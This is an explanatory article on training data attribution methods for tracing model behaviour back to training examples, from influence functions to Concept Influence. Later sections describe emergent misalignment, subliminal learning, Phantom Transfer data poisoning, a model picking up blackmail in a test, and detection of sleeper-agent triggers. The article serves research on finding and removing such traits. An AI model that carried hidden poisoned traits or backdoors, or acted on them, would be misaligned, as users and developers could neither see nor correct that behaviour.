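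A row's leverage is how much the model's prediction for that row rises when its target rises by 1. Dividing a row's estimate by one minus its leverage makes the estimate exact in this model: 0.222 / (1 − 2/3) = 0.667, and likewise for the other two rows. For logistic regression, a formula with the same kind of denominator gives a close approximation. The leverages of all the rows add up to at most the number of parameters, so in a dataset with a million rows and a hundred features, a typical leverage is tiny and the correction hardly matters. A large network can have more parameters than training examples, in which case this limit no longer guarantees that a typical leverage is small.

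The last column splits the prediction of 8/3 into the part that comes from each training target, which is possible because a ridge prediction is a weighted sum of the targets. Row 2 contributes the most, 4/3, but removing row 3 harms the prediction most. Without row 2, the model can still learn from row 1 that the output rises with x₁, but no other row provides the information in row 3. Some attribution methods for networks, such as representer points, produce the same kind of split, so the example with the largest contribution may not be the one whose removal has the largest effect.

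### Why the curvature matrix is expensive

Even a small network with a million parameters has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries. Building the matrix takes time proportional to the number of training examples times the square of the number of parameters, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters.

Koh and Liang avoid building it. The formula needs only the vector s = H⁻¹∇q, and there is a standard trick for computing H times any vector in about the time of one gradient. An iterative method can then find s by repeated multiplication. One such method, LiSSA, starts with r = ∇q and repeats

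r_new = ∇q + r − Hr

estimating Hr from a few randomly chosen examples at each step. If r stops changing, then Hr = ∇q, so r is the vector we want. (The method first scales the loss down so that the iteration settles.) The investigator computes s once per query and then takes its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations for an accurate answer, which is slow when a single gradient is already expensive.

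A team led by Roger Grosse and Juhan Bae, at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, scaled influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which relies on the structure of a network's layers. For a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, the gradient of the weights at each token is the product of two vectors: a, and the gradient g with respect to the layer's output. EK-FAC makes three simplifications:

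- It ignores curvature between different layers, so each layer gets its own, smaller matrix.
- It treats a and g as statistically independent. The layer's curvature then factors into two small matrices, the average of aaᵀ and the average of ggᵀ, which are cheap to invert.
- It corrects part of the resulting error by measuring, along each principal direction of the factored matrix, how much the gradients really vary.

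For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors together have about 34 million. EK-FAC also starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the true Hessian. This approximation treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, which rules out downward curvature, so adding a little damping guarantees that the matrix can be inverted.

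The other step that required a lot of compute was calculating the gradients of the training examples. The team shared this computation across many queries by scoring them in one pass over the data. According to Rohit and Laird, the team found that the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the query in larger models, but words with it in smaller ones. Influence also dropped sharply when key phrases appeared in a different order.

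Three years later EK-FAC is still in use, and much of the progress since has been in handling gradients. Storing the full gradient of every example is impossible for a large model, so current methods compress each gradient with a random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix with few rows and roughly preserves dot products. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that can compress each example's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers per layer. For a model with 110 billion parameters and 560 scored layers, that is about 2.3 million numbers per example. On four GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each, the library computed EK-FAC scores for this model at 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second. At that rate a million sequences take about two days, but a trillion tokens of training data would take eleven years. Investigators of large models therefore score only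 a sample or a shortlist, and miss any influential examples outside it.

### Following the path of training

An influence function looks only at the end of training. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, adds up what each example did along the way. A training step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z, θ), so it changes the query by about −η · ∇q(θ)·∇ℓ(z, θ). Summing over the steps that used the example would give its total contribution. In practice the investigator saves the parameters at a few checkpoints and computes

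TracIn score = −Σ over checkpoints k of η_k · ∇q(θ_k)·∇ℓ(z, θ_k)

TracIn requires the checkpoints, the learning rates and one gradient per example per checkpoint, but no curvature matrix. If only the final model is available, its sum over checkpoints reduces to a single dot product of two gradients, which some investigators use as a quick score.

TracIn adds up the immediate effect of each training step but doesn't account for how later steps change that effect. Suppose we train the three-row regression by gradient descent on all three rows at once, with a step size of 0.1, until it reaches the best weights, and then continue for another 100 steps. At each of these extra steps, row 3 pushes the prediction up by 0.1 and the penalty pulls it back by 0.1. The model doesn't change, yet row 3's TracIn score grows by 10, nearly four times the prediction itself.

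The remedy is to follow each push to the end of training, which researchers call unrolling. If we leave an example out of one step, the parameters after that step differ by η∇ℓ(z, θ). The next step multiplies the difference by (I − ηH), because wherever the loss curves upwards gradient descent pulls the two runs back together. Every later step multiplies it again:

shift in the final parameters ≈ Σ over steps t that used z of [ product over later steps s of (I − η_s H_s) ] · η_t ∇ℓ(z, θ_t)

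For w₂ in the regression, the multiplier is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. Each push of 0.1 on the prediction shrinks to 0.08 after one more step, then to 0.064. Over a long run, what remains of these pushes adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, which equals the influence function's estimate for row 3. So influence functions give the same result as unrolling when training has settled at a minimum and stays there. If training stops early or runs through several stages with different data, the two results can differ greatly.

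Unrolling a real run is hard because the formula needs the curvature at every step. Two methods handle this differently:

- SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues (2024), divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. It then needs only a few checkpoints per segment, with an EK-FAC approximation at each.
- MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), computes the sum without this simplification. It replays the run and works backwards from the last step, starting with the gradient of the query and multiplying by (I − ηH) for each step it passes. At each step it takes the dot product with the gradients of the examples in that batch. One backward sweep scores every training example for one query, but the replay has to reproduce the original run, including the order of the batches.

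Both methods still estimate the effect of a small change in weight, so they share the error that leverage causes in the regression, but they also take the training history into account. In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) stress that an example's value depends on what the model already knows: text that helped form an ability may add nothing once the model has it, and text that was useless early may help later. The final parameters alone don't contain this information.

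The formula above also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. Leaving out an example changes these averages as well as the parameters, and a 2026 method called AdamW-influence tracks both changes through later training steps.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark gives a rough idea of how much time and memory it takes to follow the training path. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, for 16 more steps, whereas a real training run has many thousands. They then scored 512 training sequences for 64 queries on one GPU. With one software library, EK-FAC took 171 seconds, SOURCE 846 and MAGIC 1,265. Their own library ran EK-FAC in 17 seconds, so the software can matter as much as the method. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, SOURCE took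 almost eight hours, and MAGIC ran out of memory on a GPU with 183 gigabytes.

### Learning from many trained models

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimate the effect of each training example without using gradients. The investigator trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data, perhaps half the examples at a time, and records the query for each model. The next step is to fit a linear regression that predicts the query from a list of ones and zeros showing which examples were in the subset. An example's score is its regression weight, which is the average change in the query when the example is present, over many versions of the rest of the dataset.

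The three-row regression has only eight subsets, so we can train on all of them. An ordinary linear fit with an intercept gives the rows scores of 0.53, 1.13 and 1. Row 1's score is far higher than its removal effect of 0.067 because row 2 is missing from half of the subsets, and including row 1 has a larger effect when row 2 is missing.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat datamodels as a kind of ideal that is usually too expensive. Accurate scores may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models, although the same models serve for any number of queries. TRAK, their own method, aims for similar scores from a handful of models:

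1. Treat the network as linear in its parameters near their final values. A classifier then behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of the network's output.
2. Shrink each gradient with a random projection, so that the logistic regression has a manageable number of features.
3. Apply the known formula for removing an example from a logistic regression. In simplified form the score is φ(query)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z) · (1 − p), where φ is a projected gradient, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of z.
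4. Repeat for several independently trained models and average, so that the result depends less on the quirks of one network.

The factor (1 − p) brings the score close to zero for any example that the model labels correctly with confidence. The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the curvature matrix and has only as many rows as the projection has dimensions. Park and colleagues estimate that TRAK takes 100 to 1,000 times less computation than datamodels of the same accuracy.

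Data Shapley, by Ghorbani and Zou (2019), applies the Shapley formula from the previous section to training examples. Here v(S) is the value of the query, or the test accuracy, for a model trained only on the subset S. For the three rows, the Shapley values are 0.53, 1.13 and 1. These match the datamodel scores because no interaction involves more than two rows; in general the scores can differ, since the two methods weight subset sizes differently. The Shapley values add up to the full prediction of 8/3, which makes Data Shapley attractive for dividing a payment among the people who supplied the data. Computing the values exactly requires training a model on every subset, so researchers estimate them by sampling random orders of the examples, which still takes thousands of training runs.

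In-Run Data Shapley, by Wang and colleagues (2025), computes Shapley values during a single training run. At each step, it scores the examples in the batch by how the query would have changed if only some of them had contributed to the update. To a first approximation their contributions add up, so the Shapley value of an example is −η · ∇q·∇ℓ. This is the quantity that TracIn sums, but computed at every step rather than only at checkpoints. A more accurate version also accounts for interactions within the batch. The scores add little computation because they use gradients that training computes anyway. However, the developer has to choose the query before training starts, so the method doesn't help when a deployed model does something that nobody had thought to measure.

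### Choosing a method

| Method | What a score estimates | What the investigator needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the example | Removal effect | Training code, all the data | At least one training run per example |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Effect of a small change in weight, near the final parameters | Final model, training data | A curvature estimate, then one gradient per example |
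| TracIn | Sum of immediate effects during training | Checkpoints, learning rates | One gradient per example per checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Effect of a small change in weight throughout one run | Checkpoints, learning rates | A curvature estimate for each segment |
| MAGIC | The same, with fewer approximations | An exact replay of the run | A backward pass through training for each query |
| TRAK | Average effect over several models | A few trained models | One projected gradient per example per model |
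| Datamodels | Average effect over random subsets | Training code, all the data | Thousands of training runs, shared by all queries |
| Data Shapley | Average contribution over all orders of arrival | Training code, all the data | Thousands of training runs |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Contribution to each step of one run | A query chosen before training | A small addition to one training run |

For a network downloaded from a public website, the options are influence functions and a plain dot product of gradients. A developer who kept checkpoints can use SOURCE or TracIn. SOURCE better predicts the effect of removing an example, because TracIn also counts effects that later training undid. MAGIC suits explaining one particular model after a short training run, such as fine-tuning on a small dataset. Datamodels and Data Shapley are realistic for small models and for questions about the training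 procedure. With any of these methods, it makes sense to retrain without the top-scoring examples before acting on a ranking. A later section describes this check.

### When examples act together

The common practice of scoring a group by adding up its members' scores can go badly wrong when the group contains duplicates.

If a second copy of row 2 replaces row 1 of the regression, the data contain (2, 0) with target 2 twice, and the prediction at (2, 2) is 2.778. Deleting either copy lowers the prediction by 0.178, because the other copy remains. Deleting both lowers it by 1.778, ten times as much. Adding the two individual effects gives 0.356, a fifth of the actual effect of deleting both, even though each individual effect is exact. The influence function gives 0.099 per copy and 0.198 for the pair, a ninth of the actual effect.

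Adding data produces the opposite error. If the dataset starts with neither copy, adding one raises the prediction by 1.6. Doubling that gives 3.2, but adding both copies raises the prediction by only 1.778. Sums of single scores therefore understate the effect of deleting a redundant group and overstate the effect of adding one. Data Shapley gives each copy half of the joint effect, 0.889, which divides the credit fairly but doesn't predict the effect of removing or adding one copy.

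Additive scores cannot represent redundancy. The linear fit behind the datamodel scores has the same limitation. It predicts 2.9 when all three original rows are present, but the true value is 2.67.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for interactions. They start from the usual estimate of how far the parameters shift when a group S leaves the training set, δ = (1/N) · Σ H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), summed over the group. The standard formula multiplies δ by the gradient of the query. They also include the curvature of the query, H_q:

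removal effect of S ≈ ∇qᵀδ + ½ · δᵀH_qδ

Since δ is a sum over examples, the second term is a sum over pairs of examples. When the query is a loss, a pair usually adds a positive amount if the two examples' parameter shifts affect the loss alike, and a negative amount if they affect it in opposite ways. Heo and colleagues prove for logistic regression that similar inputs with the same label give a positive term and are redundant, while similar inputs with different labels give a negative term and complement each other. For example, a picture of a cow and a similar picture of a camel together help a model learn the boundary between the two classes more than their separate scores suggest.

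They compared the estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples chosen to be difficult. The extra term improved the ranking of groups in all six combinations and raised the rank correlation by 0.67 in one of them.

Heo and colleagues tested the effect on data selection by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 5% of about 270,000 instruction-following examples, chosen separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for a random choice. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the results were 19% and 47%. The highest-scoring examples resemble one another, so a selection made only of them is repetitive. With the interaction term, the method picks examples one at a time and lowers the scores of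 candidates that duplicate those already chosen. This raised the average to 66.9 and the arithmetic result to 53%, though simply choosing examples that resembled the task reached about 58% on the arithmetic problems.

The new term accounts for the curvature of the query but keeps the standard estimate of the parameter shift, so it corrects only one of two errors. If the query is linear in the weights, as the prediction in the regression is, H_q is zero and the term vanishes, so the estimate for the two copies stays at 0.198. If the query is instead half the squared error against a target of 4, deleting both copies raises the loss by 3.75, but the extra term only moves the estimate from 0.24 to 0.26. The estimate is still far too low because the formula for the parameter shift still uses the curvature that the two copies supply.

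Using the copies' joint leverage corrects the estimate for the regression. Each copy has a leverage of 4/9, so together they have 8/9, and dividing 0.198 by 1 − 8/9 gives the correct 1.778. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues (2020) makes a second-order correction to the parameter shift in general models, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable on neural networks, where the parameters need not shift smoothly as the group's weight changes. Two copies in a dataset of three rows are an extreme case, and a small group in a large, varied dataset will usually have less leverage. But when a group provides most of the evidence for a behaviour, the reliable way to measure the group's effect is to delete all of it and retrain.

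## Finding the features inside the training examples that mattered

In the hospital dataset, influence scores singled out four training patients, each described by 127 features. Someone still had to notice that their age set them apart. Training-feature attribution automates this step by applying a feature-importance method to a data attribution score.

### Scoring the score

The procedure has three steps:

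1. Choose a query and score the training examples, with an influence function or another method from the previous section.
2. Take a high-scoring example with input x and label y, and treat its score S(x, y) as a function of x. The label and the trained parameters stay fixed.
3. Measure how much S depends on each feature of x.

The cheapest way to carry out step 3 is to take a gradient:

importance of feature k = ∂S(x, y) / ∂xₖ

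S already contains gradients with respect to the parameters, so the software has to differentiate again, this time with respect to the input. One such calculation covers every pixel of a training image. Koh and Liang computed this gradient in 2017 but, as Bacha and George point out, used it to design training images that would mislead a classifier. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, turned it into an explanation method for text, and Bacha and George did the same for images.

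Bacha and George score each training image by the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

S = cos( ∇ℓ(test image), ∇ℓ(training image) )

Comparing gradients by their cosine needs no curvature matrix. It also ignores their length, so an outlier doesn't rank high merely because the model fits it badly. The maps are noisy, so Bacha and George average each one over 50 copies of the image with a little random noise added. The same training photograph can produce different maps for different test photographs. When a training photograph contained a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person for a test photograph of a person and the dog for a test photograph of a dog.

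In one of Bacha and George's debugging cases, a network had labelled a sheep as a dog. The two training photographs that did the most harm were one of a dalmatian, which resembled the sheep, and one of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog. In the other case, the red square from the first section, they also varied the share of sheep photographs that had the square. As the share rose, the network became worse at recognising sheep without the square, and the square became more important in the maps. This is better evidence than a single striking map, although the researchers had planted the fault.

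They also ran a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on 90% of the training images and set the rest aside. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 set-aside images with the highest scores, kept only the most important pixels of each, and replaced the others with the dataset's average value. Then they trained the network for one more step on the masked image and measured the change in its loss on the test image. As a control, they repeated this with randomly chosen pixels.

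| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, most important pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The pixels ranked most important lowered the loss more than random ones did, and the gap is statistically clear up to 60% of pixels. But the top 20% helped only half as much as the top 10%, which is odd if the map ranks pixels correctly. Masking also leaves some images mostly one flat colour, unlike anything the network trained on, so the masking itself probably accounts for part of each change. The test measures what a new image adds in a single step and doesn't retrain the network, so it is only indirect evidence about what the original training images contributed.

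### A decisive feature with a gradient of zero

For features of training examples, a gradient can miss the effect of a large change completely. Take ridge regression with a penalty of 1, and suppose that only one training example has a nonzero second feature. Its input is (0, c) and its target is 1. (With c = 1 this is row 3 of the regression in the previous section.) The fitted weight on the second feature is c/(c² + 1), so the prediction for the input (0, 2) is

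2c / (c² + 1)

and the slope of the prediction with respect to c is 2(1 − c²) / (c² + 1)².

| c | Prediction at (0, 2) | Slope | Prediction after masking (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.24 | 0 |

At c = 1 the slope is zero, so a gradient map marks the feature as irrelevant, but masking the feature and refitting the model changes the prediction from 1 to 0. At c = 2 the map would suggest that the feature lowers the prediction, even though the whole prediction depends on it.

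A larger c gives the example more pull on the weight, but the target stays at 1, so a smaller weight is enough to reach it. These two effects cancel at c = 1. In Bacha and George's own ridge example from the first section, the target was c itself and grew with the feature, so the slope was positive for every positive c. Classification is closer to the fixed-target case, since a photograph keeps the label "sheep" however bright its red square is.

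A more accurate data attribution score would not help, because in this model the gradient of the influence function's score already equals the true slope, which is zero. The cosine score does even worse because the example's gradient points along the second weight for every value of c, so the cosine doesn't change with c and its gradient is zero everywhere.

A large change does help. If we set c to zero and recompute the influence score with the trained parameters held fixed, the estimated removal effect drops from 0.5 to 0. (The true effect, as in the previous section, is 1.) Integrated gradients, applied to the score with a baseline of c = 0, also assign 0.5 to the feature. Masking requires a new score for each region, whereas one gradient covers all the pixels, so in practice an investigator would mask a few dozen large regions. Using the gradient map to choose those regions would miss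 the very features that masking is meant to find, because the map leaves them out.

### From pixels to words

In text, the features are words, which an investigator can count across many training examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 film reviews to tell favourable from unfavourable ones. Some reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which reveals the answer. When the researchers changed the rating in each of 100 test reviews to the opposite extreme, 38% of the predictions flipped, showing that the classifier relied on these ratings.

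For each test review, the researchers then took the 10% of training reviews with the highest influence scores and the 10% with the lowest, found the most important word in each, and listed the words that came up most often. With one combination of methods, a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words for 98% of the test reviews. The figure was 78% with integrated gradients on the test review itself, and 64% with plain gradients. In another variant, they trained a small classifier to distinguish the most influential reviews from the least influential by their words, and listed the words with the largest weights. This found the ratings for 99% of the reviews when they scored training examples by similarity, but for only 48% when they used a gradient-based influence score. An investigator who doesn't know the fault in advance has no easy way to tell which combination will work.

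Training-feature attribution has a clearer advantage when the fault is a pattern rather than a particular word. Models that judge whether one sentence implies another tend to answer yes when the second sentence reuses words from the first. In the test set that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used, the second sentence always consists of words from the first, so highlighting words in a test example can't make the overlap stand out. Highlighting words in the influential training examples detected the pattern at rates of 38% to 81%, depending on the methods combined, compared with 17% for random highlighting. The procedure also found previously unreported faults, such as a hate-speech classifier's reliance on punctuation marks.

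Both experiments began with test examples that showed the fault. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say that building a set of such examples is the biggest challenge for methods of this kind.

Language models allow a more direct calculation. Their loss on a passage is the sum of their losses on its tokens, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. An influence score therefore splits exactly into one score per token:

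removal effect of a passage ≈ (1/N) · Σ over tokens t of sᵀ∇ℓₜ, where s = H⁻¹∇q

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t given the tokens before it. Once the investigator has s, they can compute all the token scores for a passage at once by moving the parameters a tiny distance along s and recording the change in loss at each token. Bacha and George credit the team led by Roger Grosse with applying token-wise influence to large language models in 2023.

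A token's score measures the effect of training the model to predict that token. Deleting the token from the text would also change the context of every later token. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", "Paris" might have most of the influence, but without "France" the model would have learned something else from "Paris".

### Concepts as directions inside the model

Suppose a model gives malicious advice, and we score each training example by its effect on one malicious answer. The highest-scoring examples may share the answer's vocabulary but not its malice. *Concept Influence*, published in February 2026, tries to avoid this by changing what the examples are scored against.

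At each layer, a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations a. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction v in activation space, so that the dot product v · a is large when the concept is present. One way to find v is to collect answers with and without a trait, then subtract the average activations of the answers without it from the average of those with it. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. A good number of those thousands match recognisable concepts.

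The method takes v · a for a test prompt as its query and keeps the rest of the influence function:

removal effect ≈ (1/N) · ∇(v · a(test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

This costs as much as an ordinary influence function. The paper shows that two much cheaper methods are rough approximations of it:

- Replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, and ignore how the parameters link the activations on the test prompt to those on the training example. What remains is the extent to which training on z pushes the activations along v.
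- Estimate this push as v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where y is the answer in the training data and y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. This is the projection difference, a score that researchers at Anthropic had proposed earlier.
- Drop the model's own answer and use v · a(x, y) alone. This is the vector filter. It gives high scores to text that the model would have written anyway, from which it has little to learn.

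The paper tests all four scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The team used four datasets (offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and arithmetic with mistakes), and half the examples in each were harmless. They ranked the examples by score, removed or kept the highest, trained again, and had another language model rate the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

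Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Often a small part of the data caused most of the damage. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil rating of about 1, while training on only the highest-scoring examples gave a rating roughly ten times as high. The two scores that take less compute were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the faulty arithmetic, which has no obvious connection with malice, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

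| Score | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The times for the two slower methods exclude estimating the curvature matrix. The faster scores also need only the original model, so a developer can use them to screen a dataset before any fine-tuning.

On OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, the simplest method, the vector filter, worked best. Fine-tuning a model on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest gave the same test score and an evil rating of 0.8. Some of this improvement may come from using less data rather than from attribution, since the paper also finds that evil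 ratings rise with the amount of training data, whichever method selects it.

These scores still rank whole examples. To identify the concepts inside them, the team used a sparse autoencoder to find which concepts were active in each training example, then added up the influence scores for each concept. For a model's answer to a question about revenge, ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences", because the answer happened to mention privacy and free speech. Concept Influence instead picked out slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which came almost entirely from the harmful half of the data. Removing all examples with the top concepts and retraining also changed the evil rating more when Concept Influence had chosen the concepts. This is close to what an investigator wants, a list of named features in the training data with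 a tested effect on the model. The list's quality depends on the autoencoder, which can only identify concepts it has a direction for.

### Signals that no single document shows

Reading the training data does not help when the harmful feature is invisible. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, generates only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquires the trait. According to Anthropic, this happens only if the student and the teacher start from the same base model.

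Researchers disagree about the cause of subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, report that in two open models a single vector added to the activations carries the trait. If they are right, an investigator who finds this vector could use it as the query for the whole dataset. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In that case, the same numbers might be harmless under another training method, and a score computed from the data alone would be misleading.

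Phantom Transfer is a related attack that also works between different families of models. The attacker has a teacher model answer ordinary prompts with a slight bias in favour of, for example, the United Kingdom. Student models trained on these answers come to favour the United Kingdom, even if a language model that knows about the attack first filters the data, or another paraphrases every answer. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes these defences as unrealistically strong.

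Developers have the same difficulty even when there is no attacker. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three unwanted traits that a Gemini model picked up in fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team reports that the natural remedy, filtering out training answers with undesirable properties, often works surprisingly poorly.

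A calculation shows how a dataset can teach something that none of its documents reveals. Suppose we have a biased and an unbiased answer to each of 4,000 prompts, and we compare the gradients that the two answers produce. Suppose also that, along some direction, the bias contributes a difference of 0.1 in every pair, while ordinary differences in wording contribute random noise of typical size 1. The noise in any one pair is typically ten times as large as the bias, but averaging over all the pairs shrinks it to 1/√4000, or about 0.016, which is about a sixth of the bias. Training adds up gradients in much the same way, so the student learns the bias although a reader can't see it.

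*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used the biased and clean versions of the Phantom Transfer datasets to test GradDiff, a method for identifying the hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. Its name suggests that it compares gradients, as in the comparison above. The detailed results below come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary, so they are provisional.

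The experiment used four hidden subjects: Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. GradDiff returned descriptions of internal features, which pointed to US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These are strong clues, but someone still has to infer Reagan from "US politics". A rival method, ActDiff, produced descriptions that were less closely connected to the subjects. Internal activations can still be informative in easier cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject.

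Rosser and colleagues also looked for the documents responsible, this time knowing the trait. After training on the biased data, the student mentioned the hidden subject in 63% of its answers. They then replaced 1% of the biased documents with their clean counterparts and trained again:

| How they chose the 1% | Answers that mention the subject |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
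| By a language model that judged the documents | 54% |
| With MAGIC | 37% |
| With SwapMagic, their own variant of MAGIC | 31% |

If these figures hold up, about 40 of the 4,000 documents account for half of the effect. A score that tracks the training run finds these documents, but a judge that reads them mostly misses them. The conditions were favourable, though, because the teacher and the student were the same model and every biased answer had a clean counterpart. According to Barlark's summary, the methods were slow and expensive, and the researchers' preliminary attempts in more realistic settings failed.

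### What a person has to supply

None of these methods works from the model and its training data alone.

| Method | What a person supplies | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or masking map | A query and, for masking, a replacement value | Highlighted parts of a training example |
| Counting influential words | Test examples that show the fault | A list of words |
| Token-wise influence | A query | A score for each token |
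| Concept Influence | A direction for the concept and a test prompt | A ranking of training examples |
| Projection difference, vector filter | A direction for the concept | A ranking of training examples |
| Grouping by autoencoder features | A trained autoencoder with labelled features | A ranking of concepts |
| GradDiff, as tested | A biased and a clean version of the dataset | Descriptions of features |

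The direction for a concept is the hardest of these inputs to obtain, because the investigator has to suspect the trait before she can collect examples with and without it. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* extends the approach from personality traits to arbitrary behaviours, and to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the investigator still has to specify which behaviour to look for.

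Comparing two models can remove this requirement. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns its directions from two models together, such as one model before and after fine-tuning, so it can pick out concepts that only one of them has. *Concept Influence* reports, in a summary of the work, that such features detected training data that inserted a "sleeper agent" trigger, a phrase that switches on hidden behaviour, without prior knowledge of the trigger. The investigator needs a copy of the model from before the suspect training, which developers usually have but outside auditors often lack.

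## Checking an attribution by changing the data and retraining

An attribution score predicts the result of a training run that nobody has carried out: if we change this part of the data and train again, the query will move by this much. Researchers check such predictions in four main ways, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. A person reads the top-ranked examples and judges whether they look relevant.
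2. The researchers plant a cause in the data and see whether the method finds it.
3. They remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes.
4. They retrain on many different subsets of the data and compare the outputs with those that the scores predict. The linear datamodelling score summarises this comparison.

### Plausible examples and known causes

Reading the top-ranked examples catches obvious failures, such as a list of blank pages, but not much else. In Chang and colleagues' experiment on facts, a judge looking for sentences that state the fact would have preferred the list that had less effect on the model.

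Agreement between methods is weak evidence too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks with seven fine-tuned language models. The methods draw on four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model, and shared words. Methods that use the same source agreed moderately on how to rank the whole dataset, while those that use different sources agreed little, to a degree that varied by task. So the rankings can't all be good estimates of the removal effect. The comparison can't show which ones are, because methods that agree may share the same error.

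If researchers plant a cause in the training data, they know the right answer in advance, as with the red square in the sheep photographs. For image generators, *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) describes "add-one-in" training, which means training an existing generator further on one new picture of an object, or on a small collection of pictures in one style. A good attribution method should then rank the new pictures highly for the images that the altered model produces. This is an easy test, because the new pictures come last in training and are the only ones used in that round.

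A harder version of this check uses a cause that was already in the data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style language models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences that contain the pattern. One pattern is the use of "anymore", which needs a negation: "I'm not playing anymore" is grammatical, but "I'm playing anymore" is not. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which gave evidence that the missing sentences mattered. Then they scored five million training sentences with three gradient-based methods and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern.

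The best method reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", at most 51% for questions and for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, where a hit had to mention both halves (Paris and France, for example), the best results were 35% with a mixed collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100% on reflexives because it can match the reflexive word itself. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent of the three gradient-based methods, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

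The result for facts is less certain than the others. Deleting the sentences that support a fact often did not remove the fact from the model. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell by only 3.7 points from 18.8% in one collection and by 3.2 points from 20.5% in the other. These small drops left 52 facts to test in the first collection and 261 in the second. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained with a single random seed.

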